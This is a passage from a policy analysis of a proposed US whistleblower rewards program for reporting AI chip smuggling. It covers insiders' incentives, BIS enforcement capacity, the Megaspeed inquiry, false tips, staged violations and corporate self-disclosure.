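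Of the things that might deter an insider, physical risk is the hardest to estimate. The charges in these cases concern fraud and smuggling, not violence. In the Texas case, the smugglers thought an undercover agent had stolen their chips, and one of them offered $1 million to get the goods back. That one response is weak evidence of how they would treat a coworker who talked to the police.

That offer does show how much money smugglers can find at short notice. Chen (2026) reports in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* that Chinese buyers, including the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, are willing to pay almost any price for AI servers. A smuggler with such customers can afford to pay an employee to keep quiet. A $20,000 bonus this month is worth more to the Malaysian employee than the expected award, and he can get it without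 convincing an agency in Washington of anything.

### Would money move the people who know?

One reason for optimism is the number of people who had useful evidence but no financial reason to share it. The logistics representative had taken photographs before the agents interviewed him, and the relabeler already suspected that his work was wrong. The IT employee cooperated and someone tipped off the Singapore police, both without payment. IAPS adds that the SEC's program has received reports from more than 130 countries, so distance alone doesn't keep people from contacting a US agency.

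The same cases can also be used to argue that people who know about smuggling are rarely willing to report it. Most of the people who knew where the servers were going were making money from them, and many lived beyond the reach of US courts. The two Texas witnesses who had handled the labels talked only after the authorities reached them. Neither the IT employee nor the relabeler is known to have reported anything during the months when a reward could have mattered, had one existed.

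The insiders in these cases stayed silent when nobody was offering to pay them, so the cases don't show what insiders would do for $5 million. Research on fraud suggests that some would report, especially at large American companies.

Compliance staff, sales support staff and logistics workers who deal with a large US seller seem more likely to come forward than the owners and trusted employees of small foreign resellers. These workers can see part of a scheme without profiting much from it, and their evidence could lead to a collectible fine. The resellers' owners and trusted employees often know the whole route, but they have the most to lose and little to gain unless they can implicate a larger company. BIS might still learn about a reseller from a forwarder or from a salesperson who sold it the servers.

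Insiders who are willing to report still need to know that a reward exists. The relabelers in the Texas case organized their work in Mandarin, and one of them learned about export controls from Chinese video platforms. He would be unlikely to hear about a reward that Commerce announced only in English on its own website. Commerce could advertise the program in Mandarin and Malay and send notices to warehouses and freight companies. This would cost little, but the information would have to reach insiders before agents arrived to question them, because after that a witness could no longer claim the reward.

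## What BIS would do with the tips

A whistleblower cannot earn a reward until BIS turns the tip into a case. The bureau already investigates reports it does not pay for, and tips eligible for a reward would join the same queue.

### How a lead becomes a case

BIS takes reports through an online form, a hotline and email. It also gets leads from customs records, bank reports that FinCEN passes on, other agencies, and companies that report their own violations. Analysts compare each lead with export declarations, license applications and earlier cases. If a lead looks promising, a special agent investigates it. These agents are federal law enforcement officers who can serve subpoenas, carry out search warrants, seize goods and make arrests, but only in the United States.

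Abroad, BIS relies on export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates. An officer can conduct a post-shipment verification, visiting a buyer to check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The officer sees only what is in the building that day, so a tip naming the warehouse that actually holds the servers could make the visit far more useful.

If BIS expects an imminent violation, it can bar a company from receiving US exports for 180 days without first holding a hearing. This may be the best use of a tip about servers still on a dock, although the order brings in no money.

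At the end of an investigation, BIS can close the case, send a warning letter, seek a civil fine or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. It can also pursue a civil case alongside a criminal one. Civil cases are easier to win because BIS only has to show that a violation was more likely than not, but they can't lead to prison sentences.

The choice between civil and criminal penalties could matter more to a tipster than the quality of the tip. For a single illegal sale of $100 million, a civil fine could reach $200 million and the award $60 million. A criminal fine for the same sale would be at most $1 million, so even if criminal fines count toward awards, the tipster would get at most $300,000. Forfeited profits would not increase the award.

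Most chip smuggling cases so far have been criminal. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice say that 17 defendants have been charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration, while none of BIS's civil fines in fiscal 2025 was for smuggling AI chips.

### Agents, money and the 60-day rule

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025, of which $87 million went to export enforcement. Congress raised the bureau's funding by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, to about $235 million, and IAPS reports that BIS plans to use the increase to hire more agents. Before the increase, the bureau had roughly 150 special agents and about a dozen export control officers. In 2025, a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, including Singapore and Malaysia.

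The table shows estimates of how much work Commerce would have if it judged every report within 60 days and investigated the credible ones, as the Senate bill requires. BIS has never run such a program, so the estimates rest on illustrative assumptions: screening a tip takes 10 hours, one tip in five is credible, an investigation takes 500 hours, and a full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year.

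| | 150 tips a year | 500 tips a year | 1,700 tips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable program | FinCEN in 2023 | None | CFTC in fiscal 2025 |
| Tips awaiting a decision at any time, if each takes 60 days | 25 | 82 | 279 |
| Hours of screening | 1,500 | 5,000 | 17,000 |
| New investigations | 30 | 100 | 340 |
| Hours of investigation | 15,000 | 50,000 | 170,000 |
| Full-time staff needed | 10 | 32 | 110 |

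At $250,000 per employee, the middle case would cost about $8 million a year, or nearly a fifth of the 2026 increase. The high case would cost $27.5 million a year and require 110 employees, almost three-quarters of the number of agents BIS had.

Screening is less than a tenth of the work in every column, so BIS could probably meet the 60-day deadline. The duty to investigate every credible tip would be harder to meet. Because the Senate text sets no minimum fine, an agent might have to open a case on a dealer who sold two servers while a much larger case waited. BIS could protect its agents' time by setting a high bar for what counts as credible, but it would then reject some good tips.

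### Does BIS need more leads?

Critics can object that more leads are of little use to an agency that can't investigate the ones it has. IAPS replies that insiders would supply better leads, with documents and context. It adds that the budget increase may ease the shortage of agents and that the program's fund could pay for investigations.

The first reply is the strongest. Customs data can show that a company bought more servers than it could use, but an agent may then need months of subpoenas and foreign requests to find out where they went. An employee with the delivery records could answer that in an afternoon. If ordinary leads take 1,000 hours each and one in ten produces a penalty, each penalty requires 10,000 hours of BIS's time. If insider tips take 500 hours each and one in five produces a penalty, each penalty takes 2,500 hours, plus 250 hours to screen the other tips. BIS could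 then get more penalties from the same number of agents by dropping its weaker leads.

Research does not show that insider cases are this cheap. Dey and colleagues studied whistleblower lawsuits and found that larger rewards came with longer government investigations. The savings are also smallest in Southeast Asia, where BIS needs a foreign government's help and new agents in California can do little. A rewards program would therefore work best if BIS also hired more officers abroad. The budget increase could pay for some of them, but the fund could not contribute until the first fines were paid.

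### The Megaspeed inquiry

In the Megaspeed case, BIS had a strong lead and an American supplier it could question. Commerce's monitoring raised suspicions about the Singapore company in 2024. Megaspeed bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment with Nvidia technology from June 2024 to February 2026, based on trade records cited in YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no prosecutor has charged it.

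Singapore opened its own investigation of Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025, over possible false declarations in server purchases. The two governments were apparently working separately. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Singapore learned of the American interest only on June 24, when BIS came to check Megaspeed's equipment.

The US departments and Singapore's ministry still describe that day differently. The departments call it an enforcement action in which BIS agents and Singapore law enforcement checked the site and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The ministry says that BIS carried out a voluntary check and that police conducted an interview the same day for Singapore's own case. According to Singapore, BIS had no power to make the company show it anything.

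#### Nvidia's contact with officials

In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the Megaspeed case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. Agents often talk to companies about the companies' own affairs, but these agents were alarmed that Teter had mentioned their boss, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). They declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the Times that Kessler replied that they should keep handling the case strictly by the book, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026).

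According to YAC News's summary of press reports, Teter called Kessler in 2025. Weeks after the call, the investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. They were separately ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications. Commerce has not said who gave the first instruction or whether either one affected the case.

Later in 2025, the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work and took over the investigation. According to the Times' sources, the transfer was meant to protect the case because some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia might have tainted it. Some headlines implied instead that Nvidia had stopped the inquiry.

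A BIS spokesman said the bureau follows the rules in all its enforcement, and a Commerce official said Kessler did not direct the agents to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia said Teter had contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments. The Justice Department declined to comment.

Most of the allegations come from unnamed officials, and the order of events does not prove that Teter's call caused the instruction. Prosecutors often take over serious cases, so the transfer alone is not evidence of interference. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the agents who had spent months on the case had to stop working on it. A tipster whose evidence implicated a large American company would have reason to worry that agents would have to stop working on that case too.

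#### Singapore's complaint

Singapore says the United States gave it little help. Its complaint mainly concerns Supermicro, which had supplied servers relevant to the investigation and, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs, provided limited cooperation. Singapore's police and prosecutors asked US authorities on July 7, 2025, to help get the company to cooperate more. They have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September 2025.

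US prosecutors later charged three people in the Supermicro case, so the Justice Department may have been protecting its own investigation, though neither government has confirmed this. Singapore's police could not check the companies' declarations against the supplier's records, and in February 2026 they concluded that they lacked the evidence to show that Huang had committed offenses over the declarations. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

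Singapore and the US discussed the Megaspeed case in Washington in mid-November 2026 (Garekar, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, 2026). They are now working on a mechanism to help enforce US chip controls (The Star, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). If the mechanism lets BIS and the Singapore police exchange company records quickly, it could help with tips about resellers as much as a larger reward would.

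#### November 2026

The two US departments published their joint statement on November 17, eight days after the Times report. They said they wanted to correct inaccurate information and credited the investigation to Commerce's monitoring. They confirmed that the Justice Department had taken the lead in the criminal case, but did not mention Teter's emails, the instruction about Nvidia or the pause.

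They also wrote that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after that, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). A purchasing clerk at Megaspeed could presumably have told BIS who supplied the chips.

On November 23, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). One of the seven is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips.

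Officials were already arguing over why the listing took so long. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "Commerce has the pen," and President Trump said of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, "He might have delayed it." Both remarks appear in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Blacklisting can cut off a company's supply, but a tipster earns nothing from it. A Megaspeed employee who had reported the company in 2024 under the Senate bill would have received updates every 90 days but, more than two years later, still no money. The inquiry could still end in charges or a large fine. So far, it suggests that BIS can find a suspicious company without a tip and that politics and poor cooperation between governments can slow even a very large case.

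### If a case stalls

A tipster could do little to force BIS to act, because courts generally refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The Supreme Court set out this principle in *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985. The Senate bill also gives tipsters no right to sue the violator themselves.

A whistleblower could take the evidence to another agency. The FBI and the Justice Department can investigate export crimes without BIS. The SEC might take a case that involved investors, and FinCEN might take one that involved sanctions. An employee in Singapore could report a false declaration to the police there.

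If he suspected that an official had blocked the case, he could complain to the Commerce Department's inspector general, who investigates misconduct in the department. The inspector general can publish findings and refer crimes to prosecutors but cannot order BIS to fine anyone.

Congress may be the most effective place to take a tip. Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the Megaspeed inquiry (Outlook India, *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*, 2026). On December 2, the chairs and top Democrats of two House committees questioned Nvidia lawyer Tim Teter behind closed doors, a day after questioning the company's chief executive (Stanciuc, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, 2026). Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, called Teter's testimony "conflicting" (Hallas,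 *Moolenaar blasts Nvidia lawyer’s ‘conflicting’ testimony to House*, 2026).

Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed two weeks after the Times report, amid criticism from lawmakers and administration officials. Public pressure probably helped, although Commerce may already have been preparing the listing. Few tipsters could count on similar attention. A clerk who reported a $5 million reseller would struggle to interest a committee chair, and going to the press could reveal his identity to his employer.

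### False and malicious reports

A competitor could accuse an honest reseller to take its customers, or a fired employee could invent a crime out of spite. A foreign government could send BIS false leads to waste agents' time or disrupt an American exporter.

An investigation can hurt a company before anyone proves wrongdoing. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the month after Commerce asked for its sales records. If a false tip about a small cloud company led to a records request, the company could lose its main supplier without learning why.

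The Senate bill has three safeguards: it requires an oath for an award, removes protection from people who knowingly lie, and lets Commerce bar repeat offenders. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, even without an oath, punishable by up to five years in prison.

These rules work best against people who send false tips for money. They do little to stop an anonymous competitor who only wants to cause trouble, or a liar in a country that won't extradite him. But those people can already send false tips to BIS, so rewards would not give them a new motive. IAPS notes that the SEC reviews all reports before taking action. BIS could do the same by checking serial numbers and customs records before it contacts a supplier or customer.

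### When staging a violation could pay

IAPS considers staged violations highly unlikely, but that depends on who pays the fine. Ignoring legal risk and any profit on the sale, the stager's gain is:

**(award share − stager's share of the fine) × collected penalty**

Suppose a company illegally sells $20 million of servers and pays a $40 million fine, and Commerce awards the whistleblower 30 percent of the fine, or $12 million. Shareholders bear the fine in proportion to their stakes.

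| Who stages the violation | Part of the fine they bear | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | $40 million | −$28 million |
| Owner of 30 percent | $12 million | $0 |
| Owner of 10 percent | $4 million | $8 million |
| Employee with no shares | $0 | $12 million |

Using a shell company would not help a sole owner, because there is no award if the company has no money to pay the fine. The scheme is profitable only if a rich company pays the fine and the person who staged the violation owns little of that company. For example, a sales manager could steer his employer into a sale to a front company and then report the sale.

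He would still take a large risk. Suppose he has a 20 percent chance of going to prison, would pay $5 million to avoid a prison sentence, and expects to lose $500,000 in income. His expected cost is $1.5 million, so staging the sale pays only if his chance of getting the $12 million award is above 12.5 percent. Someone who can manufacture excellent evidence could have a chance that high.

If Congress copied the SEC's limits on awards to participants, the manager's award would be zero and this incentive would disappear.

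A more likely abuse is for an employee to discover real smuggling and let it grow before reporting it. If he reports after $5 million of illegal sales, the maximum fine is $10 million and a 30 percent award is $3 million. If he waits until sales reach $20 million, the maximum fine is $40 million. Commerce could punish the delay by cutting his share to 10 percent, but he would still receive $4 million. His main reason to hurry is that a coworker might report first. Commerce could remove the advantage of waiting if the law let it calculate the award without penalties for sales made after he knew enough to report.

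### Would employees bypass their own company?

Companies worry that rewards will lead employees to save evidence for the government instead of raising problems internally. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, has said that its members offer anonymous internal channels for reporting illegal chip diversion. According to IAPS, the association has not specified which companies have them. IAPS also argues that such channels give employees a much weaker incentive to report than a reward would.

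An internal channel can work faster than a government program if managers are honest. A compliance officer who learns of a suspicious order in the morning can stop the shipment that afternoon, while BIS may take 60 days to decide whether a report is credible.

The SEC's experience suggests that rewards do not stop employees from reporting problems internally. IAPS says that three-quarters of SEC whistleblowers in fiscal 2021 first tried to do so, but the SEC's figure covers only insiders who won awards, not the thousands of other tipsters. It also counts people as having reported internally if they understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew of the problem.

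The SEC also gives employees a reason to report to their company first. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats the tip as received on the day of the internal report. If the company investigates and reports itself to the SEC, the employee can receive credit for what the company discloses. The Senate bill has neither rule, so a well-advised employee would go to Commerce first.

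### The race to disclose

A voluntary self-disclosure is a company's own report of its violation, made in return for a lower penalty. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, revised in September 2024, disclosure roughly halves the maximum starting point for a fine. Without disclosure, that maximum is the legal limit, usually twice the value of the sale, in egregious cases and the value of the sale in less serious ones. BIS then adjusts the figure for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the company's compliance program.

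A company loses this discount only if the government has already learned substantially the same facts from someone else and has begun an investigation or inquiry, so a tip alone does not remove it. For an egregious $20 million sale by a company that can pay, the order of events would matter as follows.

| Order of events | Maximum starting point for the fine | Award based on that amount |
|---|---|---|
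| Employee reports, BIS opens an inquiry, company discloses too late | $40 million | $4 million to $12 million |
| Employee reports, company discloses before BIS opens an inquiry | $20 million | $2 million to $6 million |
| Company discloses, employee reports the same facts | $20 million | Nothing |

A company's disclosure can therefore halve or eliminate a whistleblower's award. An employee who reported after the company could still earn something by adding facts the company had left out, such as emails showing that a director knew about the sale.

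If Commerce took the full 60 days the rule allows to open an investigation, a company that suspected someone had reported it could use that time to disclose the violation and claim the discount. BIS could shorten this window by recording a preliminary inquiry as soon as an agent began checking the tip.

Companies would have more reason to disclose quickly. Experts quoted in Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* expect the Justice Department's new fraud rewards to have this effect and warn that disclosing quickly could backfire in some cases. A company that rushes may confess to something legal or miss the worst part of the scheme. BIS's rules reduce this risk by letting a company send a short initial notice and then take up to 180 days to submit the full account.

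When a company discloses a violation because it fears a tip, BIS can be better off than if it had received the tip. The company provides its own records, pays for the internal investigation and may identify the customer who diverted the servers. BIS collects a smaller fine but needs fewer agents to get it. Under the Senate text, however, an employee who made the disclosure possible by raising the problem internally would receive nothing.

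The House versions would still let this employee claim an award. Congress could go further by adopting the SEC's 120-day rule, which would let an employee give the company a chance to stop the shipments and disclose them without losing his priority for an award.
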